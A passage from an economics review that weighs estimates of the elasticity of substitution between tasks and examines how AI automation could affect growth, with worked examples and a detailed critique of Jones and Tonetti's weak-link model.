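It does help to show whether displaced workers will move to the remaining tasks, and such moves can raise maximum output many times over. Fan's more detailed results are less encouraging. The elasticity is only 1.10 between occupations that require different kinds of skill, and 0.07 in the short run between broad groups of occupations. AI tends to affect occupations with similar skills at the same time, so the jobs that displaced workers could most easily move to are often exposed too.

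*Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable Than Commonly Thought*, by Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, reviewed 729 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers. The average was 1.9, but after correcting for publication bias and measurement problems, the paper put the US figure at 0.6 to 0.9. As with capital and labour, this elasticity is higher than σ because skilled and unskilled workers can take over some of each other's tasks.

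### A range for σ between tasks

The estimates differ largely because they measure different kinds of substitution.

| Study | Substitution between | Estimate | What it includes besides substitution between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues | Capital and labour, 121 studies | 0.3 (0.5 without the preferred methods) | Machines taking over tasks |
| Oberfield and Raval | Capital and labour, US plants | 0.3–0.5 | Machines taking over tasks |
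| Oberfield and Raval | Capital and labour, US manufacturing | 0.5–0.7 | The same, and customers switching between plants |
| Young | Capital and labour, US industries | 0.4–0.5 | Some of the tasks that machines take over |
| Bontadini and colleagues | Capital and labour, 12 countries | 0.54 | Machines taking over tasks |
| Luduvice and Pinheiro | AI and skilled workers with equipment | 0.89 | AI taking over tasks |
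| Havranek and colleagues | Skilled and unskilled workers, US | 0.6–0.9 | Workers taking over each other's tasks |
| Fan | Occupations, from the worker's side | 1.10–3.12 | Measures workers' moves, not σ |

For broad groups of tasks over about a decade, a reasonable range for σ is 0.2 to 0.7. The upper end comes from estimates for US manufacturing. The lower end is more of a judgement, because an upper bound cannot rule out a σ near zero. Estimates from supply chains are close to zero, but they describe adjustment over a few months to a year or two. Most consumer estimates based on value added or employment lie between 0.25 and 0.63.

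Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3 in their simulations, which is in the lower part of this range. They chose it partly because it matches the average found by Gechert and colleagues, even though they argue that this average is an upper bound. However, the other capital–labour estimates would allow a σ about twice as high.

A σ above one is unlikely but possible. Either most of the capital–labour estimates would have to be far too low, or people and machines would have to replace each other less easily within tasks than tasks replace each other. Values between 0.7 and one are easier to defend for periods of several decades. Oberfield and Raval calculate that if higher wages also lead firms to develop new technology, the capital–labour elasticity in manufacturing lies between their main estimate and one.

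Even the narrower range leaves a lot of uncertainty about growth. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, with all other inputs unchanged, infinite cognitive work would raise GDP by 11% if σ is 0.2 and by 158% if σ is 0.7.

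## Whether the elasticity stays fixed as production changes

Most estimates of σ describe how firms and buyers respond to small changes around their current mix of inputs. The CES formula holds σ fixed at every mix, so an estimate from years when relative prices moved by a few percent would still apply if one kind of work became a thousand times more plentiful. In practice, σ may fall as an input grows, because production shifts towards the industries that use it most and eventually cannot shift any further. But σ may also rise over time, as firms adopt methods that need less of whatever is scarce.

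### A thousandfold increase in remote work

In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* (2025), Matthew Barnett estimates what would happen if AI could do all the work that people can do from home on a computer. Barnett had GPT-4o classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and it labelled 34% of the tasks as remote. The five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations. An earlier study by Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman had found that people could do 37% of jobs entirely from home. Barnett suspects that their figure is higher because they asked what was possible in a pandemic, when people accepted lower standards.

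Output is then a CES function of remote work R and in-person work N, each starting at 1:

Y = [0.34 R^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.66 N^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If AI increases remote work 1,000-fold and σ is 10, output rises about 300-fold. If σ is 0.5, output rises only 1.5- to 3-fold, depending on how many displaced people move to in-person work and how the calculation weights the two kinds of work. If nobody moves, the formula above limits output to 1/0.66, or about 1.5, times its original level.

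Barnett considers the high value more likely, mainly because of evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic. About a third of US workers began working from home in early 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9%, partly because millions of other people stopped working. Fitting the function to US data since 2008 gives a σ of 12.9, although Barnett warns against relying on that number.

Barnett's other evidence is a review of the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers, which suggests a value near 4 after correcting for publication bias. That value implies the two groups are substitutes, but the US estimate of 0.6 to 0.9 from Havranek and colleagues implies they are complements, so this evidence could support either side. The low value of 0.5 comes from models of how consumers trade off food against other goods. Barnett calls it a pessimistic lower bound, but many estimates for firms' purchased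 inputs are lower.

### What the pandemic tested

The tasks that moved online in 2020 were the easiest to move. Accountants working from home still did accounting, and surgeons still operated in hospitals. The episode therefore shows that people can do many tasks remotely, but not that more accounting can make up for less surgery. Government payments also supported spending during the pandemic, which makes the economy look more flexible than it was. Official statistics may also have missed a loss of quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video.

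Barnett acknowledges that GDP could have fallen only slightly because a large share of work was already suitable for remote working, rather than because σ is high. Barnett argues that the distinction hardly matters, because in that case AI could take over more of the economy. But it matters a great deal for the size of the effect. If 60% of work can be done remotely and σ is 0.5, unlimited remote work would multiply output by 2.5, or by 6.3 if all the displaced people moved to in-person work. Both figures are far below 300.

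### Accountants and bricklayers

Even if σ is about 10 today, it may not stay there. One reply to Barnett divides the economy into two industries. Accounting uses three parts remote work to one part in-person work, and bricklaying uses the reverse. Each industry combines the two kinds of work in almost fixed proportions, with an elasticity of 0.01, but buyers switch very easily between the industries' products, with an elasticity of 44. Accounting starts with 34% of output.

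The elasticity for the whole economy follows from the formula that Oberfield and Raval used for manufacturing plants:

σ = (1−χ) × 0.01 + χ × 44

χ measures how much the two industries differ in their use of remote work. It starts at 0.23, so σ is about 10. Almost all of this elasticity comes from buyers switching to accounting, since neither industry can change its own mix much. As remote work becomes cheaper, accounting expands and bricklaying shrinks. Once nearly everyone works in accounting, there is no longer a difference between industries for buyers to take advantage of, so χ falls to zero and σ falls to 0.01.

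In-person work is initially 0.34 × 0.25 + 0.66 × 0.75, or 58% of the total. Each unit of accounting needs a quarter of a unit of in-person work, so output reaches its ceiling of 0.58/0.25, or about 2.3, when all in-person work moves to accounting. The table compares this economy with one that starts at the same point but keeps the same σ throughout.

| Remote work | Output, σ always 10.1 | Output, two industries |
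|---|---|---|
| ×2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| ×4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| ×10 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| ×1,000 | about 380 | 2.3 |

Until remote work has quadrupled, the two economies are practically identical. Even perfect data from that range could not show which of them we live in, although one can grow more than a hundred times larger than the other. (The constant-σ figure is above Barnett's 300 because remote work starts at 42% of the total here, not 34%.)

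The example shows that a high σ can fall to near zero, but 2.3 is not a forecast. An elasticity of 44 means that people would readily accept accounts in place of houses. The ceiling also depends on how much in-person work accounting needs. If it needs only 1%, output rises about 50-fold, even though σ still ends up near zero. Forecasting very large changes therefore requires knowing which industries could run on almost no in-person work, and how far people would accept their products in place of everything else.

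### Choosing between techniques

Both of these models hold production methods fixed. In reality a firm can often choose between several, and this can make production as a whole much more flexible than any one method. Suppose a warehouse can pack a batch of orders in three ways:

| Method | Machine hours per batch | Human hours per batch | Cheapest when a human hour costs | Most batches from 100 human hours |
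|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | less than 6 machine hours | 100 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 6 to 48 machine hours | 200 |
| C | 16 | 0.25 | more than 48 machine hours | 400 |

In the first case, the warehouse has only methods A and B. Each uses fixed proportions, so σ is zero as long as the warehouse keeps the same method. If a human hour costs h and a machine hour costs m, a batch costs m + h with A and 4m + 0.5h with B. The two methods cost the same when h is six times m. While h is below that level, wage changes don't affect the mix of inputs. When h rises above it, the warehouse switches to B and goes from one machine hour per human hour to eight.

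The measured elasticity depends on which prices a researcher observes. If the price of a human hour rises from two machine hours to five, the mix does not change and the estimate is zero. If the price rises from five to seven, the estimate is about 6. Over a range from one to 36, the estimate is 0.6.

Method B doubles the ceiling from 100 batches to 200, and method C doubles it again. The relative price of human work rises eightfold from the first switching point to the second, and machine hours per human hour also rise eightfold at each switch, which corresponds to an elasticity of one. If there were always another method that halved the human time and quadrupled the machine time, output would roughly follow the Cobb-Douglas function M^(1/3) × H^(2/3), where M is machine hours and H is human hours, and there would be no ceiling. If C is the last method anyone can find, the ceiling is 400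 batches. The long-run σ therefore depends on what methods exist or can be invented.

Hendrik Houthakker showed in the 1950s that many producers, each using inputs in fixed proportions, can together behave like a Cobb-Douglas function. In 2005 Charles Jones applied a similar idea to a single firm that discovers new methods at random and uses the best one. León-Ledesma and Satchi (2019), in *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth*, explain that Jones gets a long-run elasticity of exactly one by drawing the productivity of capital and of labour from independent Pareto distributions. These distributions have long tails, so a firm that keeps searching will eventually find methods that need very little of the scarce input.

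Growiec, in *A new class of production functions and an argument against purely labor-augmenting technical change*, found that even very slight changes to Jones's assumptions overturn that result. We have good theoretical reasons to expect a higher σ in the long run than in the short run, but they do not establish whether the long-run value is 0.4 or 1.

### How estimates mix the short run and the long run

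León-Ledesma and Satchi prove that when firms choose from a smooth range of methods, the long-run elasticity between capital and labour is always higher than the short-run one. A firm can keep its old method, so the option to change can only increase its response. They also fit US data from 1948 to 2013 with a model in which changing methods is costly. In this model, the elasticity is 0.2 just after a shock and rises towards one over the following years.

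León-Ledesma and Satchi assume a long-run elasticity of one because the shares of income going to capital and labour have been roughly stable in the long run. Their model fits the data better than versions with a single elasticity, but its swings in labour's share over medium-length cycles are only about a quarter as large as the real ones.

They simulated data from the model with a short-run elasticity of 0.2, and an ordinary regression on those data gave an elasticity of 0.6. Published capital–labour estimates of around 0.5 may likewise be averages over firms that have only partly adjusted. Such an average would be too high for the first year or two of rapid automation and too low for the decades after it.

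### Inputs in India and gas in Germany

India cut its import tariffs in the early 1990s, by more for some goods than others. The cuts were permanent, so factories had good reason to change their methods. Peter and Ruane (2026) used the resulting price changes in *Intermediate Input Substitutability* to estimate how easily factories replaced one material with another. Across eight broad categories of materials, the long-run elasticity was well above one. It was much lower over shorter periods and when price changes were temporary.

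This contrasts with the near-zero estimates from industry accounts and disasters, and suggests that time to adjust explains part of the difference. But the high elasticity applies only among materials. In a 2022 version of the study, *The Aggregate Importance of Intermediate Input Substitutability*, the long-run elasticity was still below one between energy, materials and services, and between purchased inputs and a factory's own labour and capital. These broader categories are more like the divide between automated and human work, so the Indian evidence supports a rising σ, but not one that exceeds one across that divide.

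Germany's loss of Russian gas shows how much even a tiny elasticity can help in a shortage. In early 2022 Germany imported about 55% of its gas from Russia. The head of BASF, the world's largest chemical company, warned that losing it could cause the worst crisis since the Second World War. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, compare forecasts of the economic damage with what happened. In March 2022 they and several co-authors had predicted that a cutoff would reduce output by 1% to 3% in the first year. Studies for trade unions and business associations predicted a fall of 6% to 12%.

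Russia reduced gas deliveries in June 2022 and stopped the flow through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. German GDP still grew by almost 2% that year, although it fell by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Imports from other countries replaced much of the lost gas. Industry used 26% less gas than in previous years and households 17% less. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but other industries hardly suffered, partly because they could import products that take a lot of gas to make.

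Moll and colleagues calculate that a 20% cut in gas reduces output by 20% if σ is zero, but by only 2.7% if σ is 0.05. The difference is large because gas is a small part of total costs (a share of about 1% reproduces their figure), so substituting a small amount of other inputs for gas makes up for most of the loss.

The outcome contradicts a strict Leontief model, but it does not measure σ, because nobody knows what German GDP would have been with Russian gas. GDP also did not capture the full cost, since German workers' real wages fell more in 2022 than in any year since 1950. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, adds that the predictions held because good policy preserved price signals. If the government had kept gas cheap for everyone, people would have had less reason to save it.

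A σ of 0.05 prevents most of the damage from a shortage, but it adds almost nothing to output when an input becomes plentiful, as happens with automation. At that σ, free gas would have raised German output by about 0.05%.

### Why AT&T took 90 years to automate one task

Firms may need to change much more than one input before they can use a machine well. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) studies how the American telephone company AT&T automated its switchboards. Operators originally connected every call by hand. An inventor developed a mechanical switch in 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919 and did not replace its last local operators until 1978.

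AT&T had money, scale and capable managers, and it made its own equipment. It also had a strong reason to automate. A city with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible connections between pairs of subscribers, and one with 100,000 has about 5 billion. As cities grew, service got worse and the company needed more and more operators. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and over half its workers were operators.

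Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the first 30 years of delay largely to switching being an "integral task", their term for a task connected to many other parts of the business. AT&T had built its equipment, prices, accounting, billing and customer service around operators, so it had to adapt all of these, as well as the new technology, before a mechanical switch was worth using. The later delay arose because mechanical switching paid off mainly in large cities, so it reached small towns only as the technology improved and the towns grew.

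Factories took a similarly long time to benefit from electricity. Many early adopters replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The larger gains came decades later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines to suit the flow of work. The economist Paul David used this history in 1990 to explain why computers had raised productivity so little.

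Neither case proves that all automation is slow. Feigenbaum and Gross note that hybrid corn and antibiotics spread quickly because farmers and doctors could use them without reorganising their work. AT&T was a regulated monopoly, which may have changed its incentives, although regulation tended to reward investment in equipment. Delays are most likely where a task affects many others, such as when firms need to rearrange a workflow before AI can do several steps in a row.

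### A higher elasticity or fewer human tasks

Reorganising production can raise output in two ways that look alike in aggregate data. It can raise the elasticity σ, so that doing more of the automated tasks makes up for doing less of the human ones, or it can leave σ unchanged and reduce the number of tasks that need people.

For example, if σ is 0.3 and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, a reorganisation that cuts the human share of tasks from 10% to 5% raises the ceiling on output 2.7-fold. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.46 while people still do 10% of tasks has the same effect.

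The evidence from AT&T fits a fall in the number of tasks done by people better than a rise in σ. Machines took over connecting calls, and callers did part of the operator's old job by dialling. Using census data on cities that adopted automatic switching between 1910 and 1940, Feigenbaum and Gross found far fewer operators afterwards, but more electrical engineers, mechanics, managers and service inspectors. The company needed more maintenance and supervision, as one would expect if these tasks and switching were complements.

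The warehouse example also fits this interpretation. Each method uses inputs in fixed proportions, so the elasticity within it stays at zero, and output grows only because the warehouse finds methods that need less human time. The substitution in Indian factories is different, because a factory can use more of one material and less of another without automating anything.

The capital–labour elasticity already includes the effect of tasks moving from people to machines. A forecasting model that uses it as σ, the elasticity between tasks, and also assumes that machines take over more tasks each year counts the same change twice. In such a model, σ should reflect only substitution between tasks, and reorganisations like AT&T's should appear as a rising automated share. Research aimed at the most expensive bottlenecks could change σ or raise the automated share.

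### An elasticity that rises with computing power

Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, assume that AI itself raises the elasticity. Consumers in their model choose between AI-made and human-made versions of a product. Narayanan and Pace start from scaling laws, which describe how AI models' prediction errors fall as developers use more computing power, and assume that σ rises in a similar way:

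σ(t) = δ × ln(C(t)/C(0)) = δ × g × t

The elasticity σ starts at zero and reaches one after 1/(δg) years, where g is the growth rate of computing power and δ is how strongly σ responds to computing power. With the paper's values, this takes between 4.4 years (δ = 0.15, g = 1.5) and 40 years (δ = 0.05, g = 0.5). Lower prices cannot give AI a large share of spending until σ reaches one, after which AI can take over the market quickly. In one of the paper's scenarios, σ reaches one after 13 years, and AI's share of spending rises from less than 0.1% in year 10 to more than 99.9% in year 30.

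The timing depends heavily on the formula for σ. If σ rises with the square root of time instead, a 10-year wait becomes 100 years. Narayanan and Pace present the model as a way to understand the AI industry's claims, not as a forecast, and list many things it leaves out.

The main problem is the link between computing power and σ. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, and no data in the paper connect this to what consumers will accept as a replacement for human work. Past computing offers a check. Transistors per desktop computer have increased 100-million-fold since the 1970s, and the natural logarithm of that increase is 18.4. If the same rule had applied to computers, σ would now be 0.9 at δ = 0.05 and 2.8 at δ = 0.15. The fall in computers' share of income since 2000 is consistent with 0.9 but hard to reconcile with 2.8. The check is only rough because the model is about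 AI and σ is zero at whatever start date one chooses.

The model also concerns substitution within a task. Most weakest-link models already assume that people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task. In those models, better AI mainly raises the share of tasks that are automated and the productivity of machines, while the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, need not change.

Narayanan and Pace give a counterexample of their own. Open universities have offered cheap degrees for decades, and the internet made distributing course material almost free. Yet traditional universities have kept most of their students, partly because students value being with people their age. Even a large improvement in one part of a service may do little to replace the other parts.

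### How much a slowly rising elasticity matters

Suppose σ between tasks does rise, starting at 0.3 today and increasing by 0.1 each decade. The table applies the earlier cost-share formula to the case where cognitive work, a third of GDP, becomes unlimited and all other inputs stay fixed.

| Years from now | σ | Gain in output from unlimited cognitive work | Extra growth per year over the previous decade |
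|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | +19% | |
| 10 | 0.4 | +31% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.5 | +50% | 1.4% |
| 30 | 0.6 | +84% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 0.7 | +158% | 3.4% |
| 50 | 0.8 | +406% | 7.0% |

After ten years, output is only about 10% higher than it would be if σ had stayed at 0.3. Someone forecasting the next decade can therefore treat a slowly rising σ as fixed without making a large error. After 50 years, output is more than four times what it would be with σ fixed, and growth is still accelerating because σ is approaching one.

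If σ stays fixed and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, the ceiling rises at a steady rate instead of accelerating. Over the first few decades, it would be hard to tell from output alone whether σ was changing or the human share of tasks was shrinking.

The pace of reorganisation is the most uncertain part of both calculations. Germany replaced or saved large amounts of gas within months, while AT&T took decades to change how it connected calls. AI could shorten such delays by helping firms redesign their work. But much of AT&T's delay came from replacing equipment and waiting for small markets to grow, and better planning alone would not have solved either problem.

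## A growth model with weak links: Jones and Tonetti

Forecasting growth requires an estimate of the pace of automation as well as a value for σ, and that pace depends partly on growth itself. A richer economy spends more on research, which produces the machines that automate more tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, include this feedback in a weak-link model and use US data since 1950 to set its speed. Their numbers differ between drafts. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below come from version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, rather than the later version that the National Bureau of Economic Research issued in November 2026.

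### Measuring the automated share with a language model

National accounts record what capital and labour earn, but not which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. For car making, they asked it for 100 essential tasks, such as assembling engines and installing windshields. Each had to be a task that people could do in principle and that existed both in 1950 and today. They then asked how far companies had automated each task, every ten years from 1957 to 2017. The automated share, β, is the average over all tasks.

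For US private business as a whole, β rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti use these figures to calculate the automation rate, x, the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. It averaged 1.7% in private business, 1.6% in retail and 4.2% in the computer industry.

This measurement is the least reliable part of the paper. In version 0.3, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "key 'weak link'" in their results. They plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary. The task lists also leave out work that did not exist in 1950. The model treats a new activity such as repairing computers as a new way of doing an old task. If such activities counted as additional human tasks, the automated share would have risen more slowly.

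### Separating the progress of machines from that of people

In the model, TFP growth has two parts:

TFP growth = (people's progress + other progress) + s_K × (machines' progress − people's progress)

Progress here means the annual growth of productivity at a given task, and s_K is capital's share of income. "Other progress" covers everything that affects all tasks equally, such as better products or better allocation of resources. If machines improve faster than people, productivity grows faster at the tasks machines do, and s_K measures the weight of those tasks.

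Switching a task from a person to a machine adds nothing by itself, because a firm automates the task when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. If wages and rents stay the same and the difference is 3.6% a year, the machine does the task at half the worker's cost after 19 years.

To estimate the two rates of progress, Jones and Tonetti start with labour productivity, which grew by 2.3% a year between 1950 and 2023 after adjusting for changes in labour's share of income. Workers' concentration on fewer tasks contributed x/(1−σ) a year, or 2.4% with x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3. That leaves −0.1% for people's progress and other progress combined. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, so machines must account for all of it. Because capital received 35% of income on average, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points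 a year faster than people.

The finding that people have barely improved at their tasks is less surprising because the official data already exclude the effect of more education. Jones and Tonetti also doubt that a college graduate today, without a computer, is much better at inverting matrices than one in 1950.

The calculation also requires an assumption about which tasks machines take over first. If machines take over tasks that use little labour, workers who move to the remaining tasks add little there. Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average human task. They base this on Moravec's paradox: tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa, as with walking. When tasks are complements, the tasks people are worst at absorb the most labour, so automating them first frees many workers.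 Under this assumption, the 3.6 points are a minimum.

The table shows how the results for private business depend on σ and on the automation rate.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's and other progress, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' lead over people, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
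| TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | no figure given |

At σ = 0.3, machines' lead in the paper's six sectors ranges from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers. At σ = 0.1, it falls below 3 points in private business, agriculture and software.

An error in the automation rate matters more. If ChatGPT's figure is twice the true one, the guaranteed lead in private business almost disappears. The same happens if the figure is right but newly automated tasks used only half as much labour as the average human task, because both errors affect the formula in the same way. In either case, machines may still have improved much faster than people, but the data would no longer prove it.

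### What would have happened without automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti then ask how much TFP would have grown if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at the third of tasks they already did. Because σ is below one, those tasks would have taken a shrinking share of spending, and capital's share of income would have dropped to almost zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42%. Rapid progress in a shrinking part of the economy adds little to total growth, so TFP growth would have been at least 87% lower.

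This loss is 57% at σ = 0.1, where tasks are hardest to replace, and more than 100% at σ = 0.5, meaning that TFP would have fallen. The loss is smaller at the lower σ because moving workers to fewer tasks then adds less to labour productivity, so the calculation attributes less of past growth to machines and more to people and other sources.

The loss also depends on when automation stops. Stopping it in 1987 would have reduced later TFP growth by 57% in car making, 50% in retail and 20% in computers. These figures are lower partly because the loss had less time to build up.

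How much growth the paper attributes to automation therefore depends on what one counts. Automation accounts for none of it if one counts only the moment a task switches to machines, and for most of it if one counts what the machines did afterwards. Jones and Tonetti compare this with asking how much growth comes from new companies, where the answer is very little if Google counts as new only in its first year.

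The 87% applies to TFP, which is only part of economic growth. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, puts automation's share of economic growth at around half. The 87% calculation also assumes that inventors would have made the same progress without any prospect of automating new tasks. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research would probably have shifted elsewhere. Some of that research might have made people better at their tasks, so the real loss could have been smaller.

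### The loop from automation to ideas

To project growth forward, Jones and Tonetti add a stock of ideas, Q, which grows as the economy does research:

growth of Q per year = constant × R^λ × Q^(φ−1)

R is research spending, which Jones and Tonetti keep at a fixed share of output. Based on earlier studies, they set λ to 1 and φ to −2, so new ideas get harder to find as ideas accumulate. For Q to grow at a steady rate, R has to grow three times as fast as Q.

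Ideas raise the productivity of machines much more than that of people. In the calibration based on private business, a 1% increase in Q makes machines about 4.1% more productive at every task and people 0.5% more productive. Machines start out good at some tasks and bad at others, so as they improve, they become cheaper than people at one task after another, starting with those they are best suited to.

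The loop closes because research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy. When automation raises output, research spending rises too, which leads to more ideas, better machines and more automation. Weak links slow the loop by limiting how much automation raises output. Better machines add less and less at tasks they already do, so the economy must keep automating new ones.

The simulations have three possible endings: full automation, 3% of tasks always needing people, and a baseline in which the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

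### Two calibrations

In one calibration, AI continues past patterns of automation, and machines initially improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2% to about 2.5% by 2075. The economy's path over the next 75 years is almost the same whichever of the three endings it is heading for. The paper also puts income per person 13% above the old trend by 2060. That is hard to reconcile with such a slow acceleration, which would take until about 2075 to produce that gain.

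Some of this acceleration may not come from automation. Jones and Tonetti start "other progress" at −0.6% a year to match the historical data, then let it rise slowly to zero. Removing this 0.6-point drag could account for much of a half-point rise in growth.

In the other calibration, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040, when income per person is about 2.4 times the old trend. Output becomes infinite before 2060, both under full automation and in the baseline. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

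These dates count from 2020, but machines in general did not start improving like computers that year, so the dates make more sense as delays. Once such a change begins, growth takes about 20 years to approach 10%, and output takes almost 40 years to become infinite.

Infinite output follows from the model's equations and is not a literal forecast. The model's only inputs are capital and labour, and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources.

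Jones and Tonetti see the two calibrations as extremes and expect a mix of the two. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of Jones's journal article, says that growth could exceed 5% a year if machines eventually take over nearly all the weak links. An editor's note in the translation says that Jones would be on leave from Stanford from 30 June 2026 to work for Anthropic. That date is three months after version 0.4.

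### When growth explodes

Whether the loop leads to explosive growth depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. When output grows by 1%, research spending also grows by 1%, and the resulting ideas and automation eventually raise output per person by Φ%. Growth explodes if Φ is above one, because each round of the loop then adds more than the one before. With Φ below one, the additions shrink and growth settles at a steady rate.

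In the baseline, Φ is approximately

Φ ≈ (people's progress + x/(1−σ)) / growth of total output

The top line is what ideas currently add to output per person. People get better at their tasks, and automation lets them concentrate on fewer of them. With the paper's inputs, people's progress is 0.5%, the automation rate is 1.7% and total output grows by 3% (2% per person plus 1% population growth). At σ = 0.3 this gives

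Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7) / 3% ≈ 0.98

The table gives Φ for other values.

| σ | Half the historical automation rate (0.85%) | Historical rate (1.7%) | Computer industry's rate (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.30 | 2.83 |

At the historical automation rate, Φ passes one when σ is about 0.32. Estimates of σ are far too imprecise to show whether its true value is above or below that threshold. At the computer industry's rate, Φ is 1.5 even at σ = 0, so no degree of complementarity would prevent an explosion in the baseline.

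These figures illustrate how sensitive Φ is to σ and x when the other inputs are held fixed. They are not new simulations, and a different σ would also change the estimates of how fast people and machines have improved. Bayesian Investor describes a later draft with σ = 0.2 in which growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fast scenario. Version 0.4 has a higher σ but slower growth, so other inputs must have changed too.

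Being just above or just below one makes little difference for decades. Using an exact formula instead of the approximation, Jones and Tonetti calculate a Φ of 0.95 for the slow calibration and 2.06 for the fast one. When Φ is below one, long-run growth per person is

Φ × population growth / (1−Φ)

With a Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1%, the long-run growth rate is 19% a year, but the economy approaches it so slowly that growth is still only 2.5% in 2075. The long-run rate also depends heavily on both assumptions. It would be 9% if Φ were 0.90, and growth would eventually fall to zero if the population stopped growing.

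### Aiming research at the bottlenecks

The most direct criticism of the model is of its assumption that a single stock of ideas improves machines by the same percentage at every task. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, responding to version 0.3, argues that research would instead go to the tasks where it is most profitable. As automated work becomes cheap, the remaining human tasks become expensive, so companies have a strong reason to focus research on them.

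Companies have always had this incentive, though. The operators' wages gave AT&T a reason to work on mechanical switching, and the historical automation rate of 1.7% includes the results of all such efforts. Directed research therefore changes the forecast only if AI makes research easier to aim or the incentive becomes stronger. A stronger incentive is plausible, since the price of human work rises as fewer tasks need it.

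Bottlenecks can attract capital as well as research. In *Data-Driven Automation*, when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, more capital goes to the tasks for which machines have the least data. Machines improve at the next task to be automated as fast as they improve at the tasks they already do, and the share of tasks that are automated keeps rising.

Jones and Tonetti's model can show how much directed research would matter, but not how likely such research is. If directed research raised the automation rate from 1.7% to 2.5% a year, Φ would rise from 0.98 to 1.36 at σ = 0.3. The model cannot represent researchers changing the order of automation, because it fixes in advance how hard each task is for machines. Jones and Tonetti chose that pattern of difficulty to fit the first 81% of tasks, and the data provide little evidence about the remaining 19%.

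Coey also questions whether other parameters would stay the same. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would make new ideas easier to find. If φ rose from −2 to −1.5, the exact formula would give a Φ of 1.14 instead of 0.95. Better machines might also make people more productive at bottleneck tasks, whereas in the model a task uses either people or machines. If people's progress rose from 0.5% to 1% a year, the approximate Φ would also be about 1.14. The 0.5% figure is itself weakly supported, since Jones and Tonetti chose it "via introspection" to be consistent with the low historical figures.

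Coey also suggests adding digital workers whose number grows with investment in AI. The model can already accommodate these to some extent. Machines are perfect substitutes for people within a task, so a digital worker is a machine that is good at many tasks. Adding digital workers would speed up growth mainly by raising the automation rate.

### If automation comes sooner

Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The essay argues that AI changed about a decade ago, when systems trained for a single task gave way to systems whose learning carries over to other tasks, so data that end between 2017 and 2023 would hardly show the effect. Bayesian Investor cites measurements by the AI evaluator METR that show AI completing longer and longer tasks, and expects physical work to follow the same pattern.

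This would require automation to proceed much faster than it has in the past. For the automated share to rise from 81% in 2023 to 99% in 2030, machines would have to take over about 34% of the remaining human tasks every year, about eight times the computer industry's rate. The fast calibration does not cover a rate close to this. Jones and Tonetti's historical data cannot rule it out, but the argument has the least evidence for the step from cognitive tests to robots that can rewire a house.

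The essay attributes the model's slow growth almost entirely to the low σ, but the table of Φ suggests that the automation rate matters just as much. Moving from the historical rate to the computer industry's rate has the same effect on Φ as raising σ from 0.3 to 0.7. This supports the essay's focus on when automation will happen.

Faster progress in AI doesn't necessarily lead to equally fast automation, because firms replace a person with a machine only once the machine is cheaper. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline, which is between the two calibrations.

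Updating the automated share would not soon show which path the economy is on. Starting from 81% in 2023, the share would be about 82% in 2026 at the historical rate and 83% at the computer industry's rate. A language model's estimates are unlikely to be accurate enough to detect that difference.

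## How other growth projections depend on the assumed elasticity

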